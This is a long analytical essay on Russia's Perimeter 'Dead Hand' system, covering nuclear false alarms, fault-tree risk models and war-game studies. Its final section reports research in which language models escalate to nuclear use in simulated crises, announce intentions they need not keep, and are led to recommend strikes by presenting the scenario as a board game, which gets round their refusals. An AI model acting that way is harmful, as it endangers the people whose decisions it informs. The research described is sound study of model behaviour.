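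According to Podvig, the Soviet Union never flew bomber patrols with nuclear weapons, so it avoided this risk. But it had accidents with armed missiles. Two exploded in their silos in 1967, and in September 1977 another exploded while a crew was loading it into a submarine in Kamchatka. Its warhead landed undamaged in the water. If any of these accidents had caused a nuclear explosion, detectors built to confirm an attack could not have distinguished it from a nuclear strike on Soviet territory.

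### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later they reported several more. The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But operators watching the satellite images saw no missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and he knew that the satellites were new and unreliable. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

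Writing on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig doubts the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he thinks Petrov did the right thing and told the truth about it. Three more command posts, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, stood between Petrov's centre and a decision. The alarm had apparently gone up this chain automatically, as others did fairly regularly, and Podvig is sure that somebody would have recognised it as false. If nobody had, the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command, because the Soviet plan was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

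Blair disagreed. He thought that Soviet leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated, and he called the incident the closest the country had come to accidental nuclear war. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the 2001 chapter in the book that Podvig edited, also seems to contradict Podvig, since it calls a launch-on-warning strike the main option in Soviet doctrine. Translation may be part of the problem, because Podvig now translates the Russian term usually rendered as "launch on warning" as "launch under attack", which means launching only after the first explosions.

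The chapter also gives a separate argument for Podvig's view. Radars normally had to confirm what the satellites detected before the network could send the "missile attack" signal that allowed a launch order. In 1983 no radar detected anything. So even under a plan to launch on warning, the false alarm would still have needed radar confirmation first.

*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, is far harsher. It calls the night "an ordinary routine moment" that the Western press turned into a legend, and says Petrov's interviews contradict each other on what the operators told him and whether his post had a red button. Vasily Lata, a retired general, told the author that the satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the control loop. This fits poorly with Podvig's finding that the military had formally accepted the system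 in December 1982, and a routine moment is unlikely to have led to a high-level commission. The article also says Petrov lost his post for disclosing the incident, but he left the army in 1984 and the story first appeared in the press in the 1990s.

Podvig makes the stronger case on whether the Soviet Union would have launched missiles, but he doesn't settle whether it would have issued the preliminary command. He admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. A preliminary command issued by mistake would have taken the Soviet system one step closer to a launch without its leaders.

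Some other Soviet false alarms reached high levels of command. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, showing off his equipment to a visiting Party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China to every higher command post, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed. In March 1979 a radar site was using the track of an American missile for calibration and processed it as if it were real. Neither alarm started the launch procedure.

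### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket launched there before, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometres on a course towards the North Pole, in view of the Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators had probably not received the notice. By all indications the warning system raised an alarm. Tsypkin writes that the Russians regarded the rocket as a potential threat for only a few minutes.

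Much of the rest of the story is doubtful. That day the news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot the missile down, although Russia had no missile defences in the area. It withdrew the story about an hour later. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident, and many accounts still say this is the only time a leader has activated such a briefcase because of a possible attack. Podvig found no knowledgeable and disinterested source who could confirm that Yeltsin used it during the incident, and he found some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to him the day after the launch.

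Tsypkin suggests a political motive, since control of the briefcase had become a symbol of authority after the 1991 coup. Yeltsin's staff made a similar show of its return after his heart surgery in 1996. If Podvig is right, the most frightening detail of the best-known post-Soviet false alarm was a politician's boast. No account of the incident mentions a preliminary command.

### The order that one division obeyed

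Officers are supposed to have less freedom to doubt an order than an alarm. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault generated an order to go on combat alert and sent it to about thirty command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, from the central post down to the missile divisions. Yarynich described the case in a book on nuclear command. One division put its unit on alert, while the other posts recognised the order as a mistake and did nothing.

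Podvig and Khodorkovsky both call this a mistaken preliminary order. A note in Podvig's 2025 paper explains that Yarynich used "preliminary command" for an order to raise readiness in a crisis, though the term sounds like the step that connects the command system for a launch. The division that obeyed could not have launched anything as a result. Yarynich is the only source, and the retellings omit the exact date, the duration and how the alert ended.

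Podvig tells the story as an example of operators behaving sensibly, and most of them did. It is less reassuring for a backup launch system, where one obedient crew is enough. If ten isolated crews each had the same one-in-thirty chance of acting on a false order, the chance that at least one would act is about 29 percent. The rocket forces' commanders also had an advantage over a crew under a mountain, because it was peacetime and they had no other reason to think war was near.

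Podvig thinks that Soviet officers often dismissed false alarms because they knew their equipment was unreliable. If he is right, some of the safety came from bad engineering, and operators who have learned to trust a better system may be slower to doubt its warnings.

### The cases under Perimeter's conditions

Suppose that in each case the country had a reserve bunker operating under Perimeter's rules, so its crew could launch only if the leader had authorized it in advance, there were signs of nuclear explosions, and contact had been lost.

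| Incident | Signs of nuclear explosions | Contact with the leadership | What the duty crew would have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, 1961 | None | Lines to the warning headquarters failed, with no report of losing Washington | Missing radar data and quiet detectors |
| *B-59*, 1962 | None, but explosions against the hull | Lost for hours | On the submarine itself, silence and blasts of unknown meaning; in a bunker at home, nothing |
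| Power failure, 1965 | Two false reports | Probably intact, though some lines may have failed | Two red lights among many yellow ones |
| Thule, 1968 | None | Intact | A report of an air crash |
| Mistaken alert order, 1970s | None | Intact | An order that looked genuine but did not permit a launch |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | None | Intact | Nothing, unless the leaders had issued the preliminary command |
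| Moscow coup, 1991 | None | Lost with Gorbachev, intact with the General Staff | A normal line to the General Staff, and possibly a dead one to the president |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | None | Intact | Nothing, unless the leaders had issued the preliminary command |
| Warren, 2010 | None | Intact, since only the missiles were out of contact | Nothing |

The table has no column for advance authority because none is known to have been in force in any of these cases. In peacetime, the lack of it alone would have stopped a launch every time. But a leader would give the authority early in a crisis, so this condition offers the least protection when the other two are most likely to fail. If Perimeter had existed during the Cuban crisis in 1962, for example, Khrushchev would have had good reason to switch it on.

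Once the authority is in force, the crew relies on the other two conditions, and the record suggests that loss of contact is the weaker of them. A relay fault, a naval hunt and a coup each caused it, though nobody in the leadership had died. The rule in the 2001 chapter refers only to the supreme commander, so the coup would have met the condition for three days while the General Staff was still working. Podvig's later description also requires the loss of the General Staff's central post, so under that version the coup would not have met the condition at all.

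The explosion condition had a better record, with one failure, in 1965, in a system that relied on light alone. Perimeter's designers seem to have understood this weakness, because the sensors that Kataev and Surikov described measured several effects. A circuit fault that imitates a flash doesn't also shake the ground, but a natural event can produce more than one of the effects. On 15 February 2013 a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, with the energy of some 400 kilotons or more. It produced a flash brighter than the sun, a shock wave that broke windows across the region, and a small seismic tremor. These were all the effects on Kataev's list except radiation. A system that required every effect would not have counted the meteor as a nuclear explosion, but one that required only two or three might have. Nobody outside Russia knows which rule Perimeter's detectors follow.

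### Attacks on radars and airfields

None of these incidents involved deliberate damage, but Ukraine has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces and warning network during its war with Russia. On 23 May 2024 its drones struck the early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite images showed damage to one building. A few days later another drone was aimed at a radar near Orsk, well over a thousand kilometres from Ukraine, but apparently did little harm. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries that its agents had driven close to several air bases, as far away as eastern Siberia, and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine counted 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps half of those destroyed.

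None of this would have met Perimeter's conditions, because no nuclear weapon exploded and Moscow stayed in contact with its forces. The less direct danger is that when a radar is out of action, officers cannot use it to expose a false satellite alarm like Petrov's in the direction it covers. They would have to either ignore the satellites or believe them without confirmation.

A leader with less information also has more reason to issue the preliminary command early, and with it to give a bunker's crew their authority. This puts the backup system into service during a conventional war, when missiles and drones are already hitting communications sites, though Yarynich would have called it caution. Some of Russia's reserve command posts are aircraft, as are some of the relays that pass orders to submarines and bombers. If attacks on air bases destroy these aircraft, the forces depend more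 heavily on buried posts and command rockets.

Conventional explosions can also shake the ground. When Ukrainian drones blew up a large ammunition depot at Toropets in September 2024, earthquake monitors registered a small tremor. It was far weaker than the tremor from any nuclear weapon an attacker would use, and light and radiation measurements would also have shown that the explosion was not nuclear.

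Russian doctrine adds to the tension. According to the 2001 chapter, the doctrine then allowed Russia to consider a nuclear first strike after an attack on key parts of its warning or command systems. The current doctrine also covers massive conventional attacks, and in Podvig's reading of the 2024 text, Russia could consider nuclear use once it had reliable data that one had been launched. Yet Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the attacks of 2024 or 2025. Podvig finds some evidence that fear of escalation has made all sides more careful, but he also thinks the potential for a catastrophic misunderstanding is higher than it has been in decades.

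### What never reached the record

Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, even though almost no documents about them are available and his evidence comes mainly from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. The delays before the known cases became public are a reason to be less sure. The American public learned of the Omaha alert after four months, but Petrov's alarm stayed out of the press for about ten years and Orlov's account of *B-59* for about forty. A fault in Perimeter would be among the most closely guarded secrets, so the lack of one on the public record is very weak evidence that none has occurred.

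Good design is also hard to separate from good luck. The bombers of 1961 would have turned back by design, whatever Power believed. Arkhipov's presence on *B-59* and the spot where the B-52 came down were closer to luck. The brigade had sent four submarines, and Arkhipov could sail in only one. The 1983 alarm could count as either, depending on what officers in three higher command posts would have done with a confirmed warning, and they never had to decide.

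Most of these people also had a reason for doubt that a bunker crew might lack. Podvig points out that Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, which helped them dismiss alarms that came without such a buildup. In a real crisis, the same expectation would make a false alarm easier to believe. Perimeter is designed to be switched on during a crisis, and *B-59* is the only case here in which isolated officers had to interpret silence and explosions during one.

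## Calculating the chance of a false retaliation

There has never been an accidental nuclear war, so analysts estimate the chance of one by breaking the path to war into steps, estimating how likely each step is, and combining the estimates. Engineers do the same for power stations and aircraft. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives the example of Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Combining these figures with an estimate of how often a punctured tank would catch fire could have revealed the danger before a burst tyre brought an aircraft down.

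### Counting alarms

The best counts of early steps towards nuclear war come from the American warning system. When one kind of sensor reports a possible attack, NORAD's officers call a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind seems to confirm it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference, and if their confidence is high, a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president. From 1977 to 1983 they called between 43 and 255 display conferences a year, about 143 on average, and six threat assessment conferences in total. They called one of the six on 3 October 1979 because a radar in Oregon had mistaken a space object for a submarine's missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls*. There is no public record of a Missile Attack Conference.

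The number of false alarms depends on what counts as an alarm. Bracken writes in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that NORAD and other commands handled about 1,500 false alarms from 1979 to 1982, but the four years with the most display conferences had only 808 of them in total. NORAD stopped publishing its figures in the mid-1980s.

In peacetime, officers have time to check an alarm. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) calculated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all long crises in which the superpowers were ready to launch on warning.

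The reason is that some alarms outlast the time available to decide. If officers take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and leaders have w minutes before they must choose, the chance that the alarm is still open at the deadline is

e^(−w/y)

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses this formula with inputs taken largely from Wallace and colleagues. Its middle value for y is 3.5 minutes. For Russian leaders in a crisis, w is about 16 minutes if the alarm suggests missiles from American silos, so the chance that the alarm is still open at the deadline is about 1 percent. At the average American alarm rate, a thirty-day crisis would produce about 12 alarms, with an 11 percent chance that at least one was still open at its deadline. But if an alarm suggests missiles from a nearby submarine, w is practically zero, so every such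 alarm is still open at the deadline.

Alarms can also overlap. If 143 alarms a year each last 3.5 minutes and arrive at random, one will begin during another about once in seven years. Bracken shows why the assumption of randomness matters. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. The jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller group escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a planned exercise. The reports came at the same time, so officers had reason to suspect they were connected.

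### A fault tree for launching on a false alarm

Barrett and colleagues combined the steps in a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster to the events that could cause it. Where any one of several events is enough, their rates add up. Where several must happen together, the probabilities multiply. An accidental war in their tree requires a false alarm, its promotion to the highest level, and a decision to launch. These are the main inputs:

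| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an American-Russian crisis | 0 to 6 percent a year, most likely 2 | One to three crises in fifty years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Alarms from one kind of sensor | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Alarms that a second kind seems to confirm | None or two a year | The same records |
| Chance that leaders launch after a top-level false alarm in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100 percent, all equally likely | No past cases |
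| The same in calm times | Anything from 0 to 100 percent, averaging 33 | One past case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |

A computer drew values from these ranges 10,000 times. The median result was a 0.9 percent chance per year that the United States or Russia would launch on a false alarm, and the mean was 2 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 percent and the range became 0.001 to 5 percent.

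The historical record can't narrow the range of estimates much. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without such a war justified rejecting only estimates above 8 percent a year.

The last two rows of the table matter a great deal, but there is almost no evidence for them. The Norwegian rocket counts as one case of a leader who considered launching and didn't, but Podvig found no reliable evidence that Yeltsin used his briefcase that day. Without this case, the average chance of a launch in calm times would rise from a third to a half. Barrett and colleagues also point out an odd effect of their method. They inferred the chance that an alarm reaches the country's leaders from the number of past alarms that had not, so a system with fewer past alarms looks worse at stopping them.

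They also assumed that Russia's warning system and launch procedures work much like the American ones. If Khromov was right that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions, the tree overstates the danger from the Soviet side. It also leaves out the Dead Hand, which launches only after explosions. Still, the tree's rule that an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis is a sign of attack would suit a backup command post. The *Appendix and Supplement* to the article, drawing on Blair, explains that NORAD treated such failures this way because it feared sabotage.

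### Estimates of nuclear war from any cause

Hellman puts the risk that nuclear deterrence fails at about 1 percent a year. At that rate, a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war in their lifetime. Using a different method, Lundgren estimated in *What Are the Odds?* (2013) that the chance of nuclear war during the first 66 years of the nuclear age was above 50 percent, which also works out to about 1 percent a year.

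The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates depend on judgements about how close past crises came to war. For example, Hellman suggests about a 25 percent chance that *B-59* would have fired its nuclear torpedo, because one of two officers reportedly wanted to. Other veterans of the mission doubt that he did.

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters.

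| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | The United States or Russia launches on a false alarm | 0.9 percent |
| Hellman | Nuclear deterrence fails | About 1 percent |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war from any cause | Above 1 percent |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | About 0.25 percent |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | About 0.05 percent |

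Barrett and colleagues' figure for one cause is more than three times the experts' figure for all causes. Barrett's team conceded that some of their inputs were probably too high, which makes the newer figures seem somewhat more believable. But nobody can test a forecaster's skill at predicting an event that has never happened.

The experts also thought "failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or mistake, would cut the total risk by 20 percent. This suggests they attribute at least a fifth of the risk, or about 0.05 percent a year, to accidents and mistakes.

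### A simple model of the Dead Hand

None of these estimates covers a backup command post that launches by mistake. The conditions in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* provide the steps for a rough model:

risk per crisis = A × E × C × S

A is the chance that leaders activate the system during the crisis. E is the chance that the detectors then register nuclear explosions even though no enemy has attacked. C is the chance that the post loses contact with living leaders at the same time, and S is the chance that the crew sends the order once both signs are present.

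Nobody outside Russia knows any of these numbers, so the ones below are only illustrative. With A at 0.1, E at 0.001, C at 0.01 and S at 0.5, the risk is

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0000005

or 5 in 10 million per crisis. With one crisis every fifty years, that is 1 in 100 million a year. Hellman gives the same figure for an asteroid impact that would cause human extinction, and Khromov said that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic impact. The match is a coincidence of invented numbers, but it shows how easily a designer could multiply a few modest safeguards and conclude that the system was safe.

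### When one event produces both signs

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the explosion signal and the loss of contact are independent. A single nuclear explosion in the capital would produce both, and it could cut the lines to leaders who were still alive in a shelter. The cause could be a terrorist bomb, an accident with one of the country's own weapons, or a stray missile.

Suppose the chance of such an event during a crisis is 0.0001. It replaces both E and C:

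0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.000005

The risk is now 5 in a million, ten times as high as before, although the detectors and cables are just as reliable. Making them more reliable would not help, because the detectors would be reporting a real explosion.

A 2005 survey offers a rough check on the figure of 0.0001. The median answer from 79 security specialists was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and 79 percent of them expected terrorists to be responsible. That implies about a 0.14 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack in any thirty days. If one in fifteen of these attacks hit the capital in question, the chance would be close to 0.0001. Barrett and colleagues thought the survey answers were probably too high, but they also warned that terrorists might choose to strike during a crisis, which would raise the figure. In their model, nuclear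 terrorism was a minor cause of war compared with ordinary false alarms. It matters much more for a Dead Hand because ordinary false alarms cannot trigger one.

Equipment can also be a common cause. In 1980 a 46-cent computer chip in the American warning system failed and generated a false report of a submarine missile attack, which led crews to prepare about a hundred B-52 bombers for takeoff. Extra radars would not have prevented this, because the fault was in a computer that processed the warnings. If one computer in a bunker both reads the detectors and checks the lines to the capital, a fault in it could falsely show the crew both signs.

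The severity of the crisis can also link the steps. Suppose that one crisis in ten is severe, that leaders activate the system only in severe crises, and that contact fails in a tenth of severe crises and never in mild ones. The average chance of lost contact across all crises is 0.01, but the chance when the system is active is 0.1, so the first calculation understates the risk tenfold. An analyst who used the average would make this error even with perfect records of how often the lines failed.

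Automatic mode sets S to 1:

| | Crew sends the order half the time | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion signal and lost contact are unrelated | 0.5 in a million | 1 in a million |
| One event produces both | 5 in a million | 10 in a million |

Removing the crew only doubles the risk here, because the crew is assumed to stop half of all false launches. If they would stop 49 out of 50, removing them would multiply the risk by 50. If they would always turn the key, removing them would not change the risk.

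### What an assured retaliation might save

The model so far includes only the accidents that the system could cause. According to Yarynich, the system also prevents some, because leaders who are sure their country can still retaliate after an attack have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

Suppose that without a backup, leaders have a 1 in 10,000 chance per crisis of launching on a false warning, and that assured retaliation halves this chance. The reduction, 50 in a million, is ten times the risk added by a crewed system in the common-cause case and five times the risk added in automatic mode. Under these assumptions, even an automatic Dead Hand makes accidental war less likely.

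This calculation assumes that the halving applies in every crisis, including the nine in ten when the system stays off. If the system reassures leaders only when it is on, and they turn it on without regard to warnings, the reduction in risk drops to 5 in a million. That equals the risk the crewed system adds, and automatic mode would add twice as much risk as it removed. The reduction is larger in Yarynich's version because leaders would turn the system on when an alarming signal arrived, which is when they would need reassurance.

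If leaders would have waited anyway, the backup only adds risk. The witnesses' disagreement about Soviet plans therefore affects the arithmetic most here. Barrett and colleagues' figures for crises imply a chance of very roughly 15 percent per crisis that one side or the other launches on a false alarm, which would make almost any backup that calmed leaders worthwhile. Khromov's account implies that the chance on the Soviet side was close to zero. If a backup adds a risk of 5 in a million and halves the chance of launching on a false warning, the two effects balance when that chance is 1 in 100,000 per crisis without the backup.

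The model above covers only accidents. A full comparison would also include deliberate attacks, which assured retaliation may deter. A Hudson Institute paper on the launch-on-warning debate describes a tension in nuclear command between the risk of deliberate use and the risk of accidents.

### Why the result supports neither side

The uncertainties in the inputs multiply, so the product is much more uncertain than any one of them. If each of the four illustrative chances could be ten times too high or too low (with S no higher than 1), the risk per crisis could be anywhere from 1 in 20 billion to 1 in 1,000. An advocate and an opponent of the Dead Hand could therefore both choose defensible numbers and reach opposite conclusions.

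Perimeter's record doesn't help much in estimating the chance of a false retaliation. The system has been in service for nearly 42 years without one, but by the test that Barrett and colleagues used, that rules out only risks above about 7 percent a year. If no leader has ever activated it, those years provide no evidence about how it behaves when it is on.

Governments could supply some of the numbers. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examines a 2011 American military instruction on detecting missiles and nuclear explosions, which states that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". The instruction refers to ten measures of the warning system's performance, but censors removed them before its release. Russia has published nothing comparable about Perimeter's detectors. The failsafe reviews that Williams and colleagues asked about would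 let officials with access to such figures do the calculation properly, but the median expert put the chance of these reviews happening at only 15 percent.

Engineers can test detectors and cables, so E and C are partly measurable. A depends on how frightened a leader is, and the chance of one event producing both signs depends on accidents and enemies that nobody can sample. Militaries measure something close to S. Hayes reports in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) that US Strategic Command treats the reliability of crews and their procedures as a probability to be tested. But these tests check whether crews follow orders, and a crew that always did so would be no safeguard against a false retaliation.

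## Experiments with politicians, war-gamers and AI models

Researchers study nuclear decisions by presenting an invented crisis and changing a single detail to see what difference it makes. They have done this with members of the British public, politicians, military officers and, more recently, AI models. Most of these experiments concern people who receive nuclear threats or who decide whether to hand authority to a machine. Experiments on how people treat a computer's advice come closest to the situation of a bunker crew on duty.

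### Are automated threats more frightening?

If Schelling was right that giving up control makes a threat more believable, people should take a nuclear threat more seriously when a computer will carry it out. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this in three British surveys, registering their predictions in advance.

The story takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to defend. Volunteers first read an ambiguous threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, and mentioned that Russian early-warning systems could detect either action. They then read an explicit threat that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first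 sign of either. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other Russian artificial intelligence would launch automatically when the early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

The first survey, in September 2023, included 800 members of the public, and the second, in February 2024, included about 1,060. Each person read only one of the explicit versions. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, so its two versions differed less than those in the first. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order.

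Explicit threats worked better than the ambiguous one. In the first survey, 35 percent of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line after the ambiguous threat, and 56 percent after an explicit one. Support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. But explicit threats also increased support for significantly higher British defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

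Automating the threat had a further effect, which differed by group. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | 39.1 percent against 38.5, no clear difference |
| Willingness to back down | Up: 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9 | Slightly up, but possibly by chance | Up: support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower |
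| Expected risk of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | 28.2 percent against 26.3, no clear difference |

In the first survey, automation did not clearly change support for military spending, perhaps because any explicit threat had already raised it. Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask the MPs about military spending.

The public found the automated threat more believable. The MPs did not, but they were still more willing to give way to it. In the journal version of the study, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The result could also be due to luck. Nine points is only ten or eleven MPs, and if automation had no effect, a gap that large would appear about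 one time in fifty. Because the study tested three outcomes, the chance that at least one would look that strong by luck is closer to one in seventeen.

The estimates of accidental use also complicate the result. An adversary's reason to back down should depend on how much crossing the line raises the chance of a launch. In the first survey, automation raised the estimated chance by 12.3 points if the line was crossed and by slightly more if it wasn't, so the difference did not grow. In the MPs' estimates, crossing the line raised the chance by about 12 points when Putin was in control and 11 when the computer was. By this reasoning, neither group had more cause to back down from the machine than from Putin. They may have wanted less danger of any kind, or assumed that Russia would switch the machine off once NATO gave way. If Russia left it on, much of the danger would have remained even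 after NATO backed down.

The machine in the story also differs from Perimeter in almost every important way. Its owner announces it and uses it to protect a conquest, and it responds to conventional weapons detected by early-warning sensors. The volunteers had no reason to doubt that it was on, whereas a real government would have to guess whether it was. If the volunteers had thought it had only a one-in-three chance of being on, the 12-point gain in belief would have shrunk to about 4.

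CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games run in early 2023 with more experienced players, who all had at least ten years of national security experience. Researchers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of artificial intelligence, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. The games don't contradict the surveys, because a rival's general level of AI is a much vaguer worry than an automatic launch system that is switched on. But they are another reason to expect such a system to have a small effect on professionals.

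### Would leaders hand over the authority?

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied what leaders do when they doubt their own command system. Their war game had 580 players in 115 teams, and about a sixth of the players had nuclear expertise. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a border region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

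Schneider and colleagues divided the teams into four groups. The first could probably disable the enemy's nuclear command system by hacking it. The second had learned that the enemy could probably do the same to them, with no clear way to fix the weakness. The third had both the ability and the weakness, and the fourth had neither. Many strategists would expect the vulnerable teams to strike early, before they lost the ability to strike.

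None of the teams that were vulnerable to hacking but could not hack the enemy used nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 21 percent of the teams that could hack the enemy and were safe themselves used them, as did 11 percent of the teams that could hack the enemy but were also vulnerable. Many players on the vulnerable teams said the weakness had made them more cautious, and one cited "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real".

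The same doubts led many teams to delegate launch authority to lower commanders or automate the launch, so that hacking central command would not stop retaliation. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would have announced that every nuclear site, submarines included, could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. In their article, Schneider and colleagues don't report how many teams delegated or automated launches, so the game shows that doubt can lead to pre-delegation, but not how often.

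One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Unlike the Soviet designers of Perimeter, it did not require signs of nuclear explosions. Under its orders, a commander who mistook a fault like the one that cut off Omaha in 1961 for hacking could have launched nuclear weapons.

In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams that could hack the enemy but could not be hacked themselves chose to hack, as did 92 percent of the teams that could both hack and be hacked. Many players thought of hacking as a mild option, but it would be dangerous if the enemy had a Dead Hand switched on. A successful hack could cut the enemy's bunkers off from their leaders, which is one of the two signs the crews would be waiting for.

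The players never met an opponent or saw the results of their plans, so a team that delegated authority never saw a commander misuse it. Schneider and colleagues also made the weakness worse than a real one would probably be. Both design choices probably made delegation look more attractive than it would to a real cabinet. The finding that frightened leaders may prefer delegation to a first strike is more likely to hold outside the game, because Eisenhower and the Soviet General Staff made similar choices.

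### AI models in simulated crises

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play through far more simulated crises than a group of human volunteers can. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test from 2024, in which Rivera and others had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

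Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides secretly chose from thirty options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and was free to lie. Occasionally the game replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew.

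At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into total war. After nuclear threats and attacks, the other side reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

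GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its earlier restraint had led opponents to treat it as easy to pressure, and some still predicted restraint when it attacked on the last turn. A government that had tested such a model only in crises without deadlines would have badly underestimated how likely it was to use nuclear weapons.

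Two more tests appeared in August 2026. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a scenario presented as a board game, because several models refuse to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly. The enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching always won. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 nearly always launched, even when they were about to win anyway. In games it was about to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 percent of the time when the instructions were in English and never when they were in Japanese. When the English instructions also told it to do all its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. When they told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent.

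Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 percent or more of its answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of questions a model chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others.

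GPT-5.2 took part in all three tests, and its willingness to use nuclear weapons ranged from almost nil to almost total.

| Test | What the model had to do | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options, with no winner or loser | Under 2 percent of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Outplay a nuclear-armed rival over as many as 40 turns | 17 percent of games |
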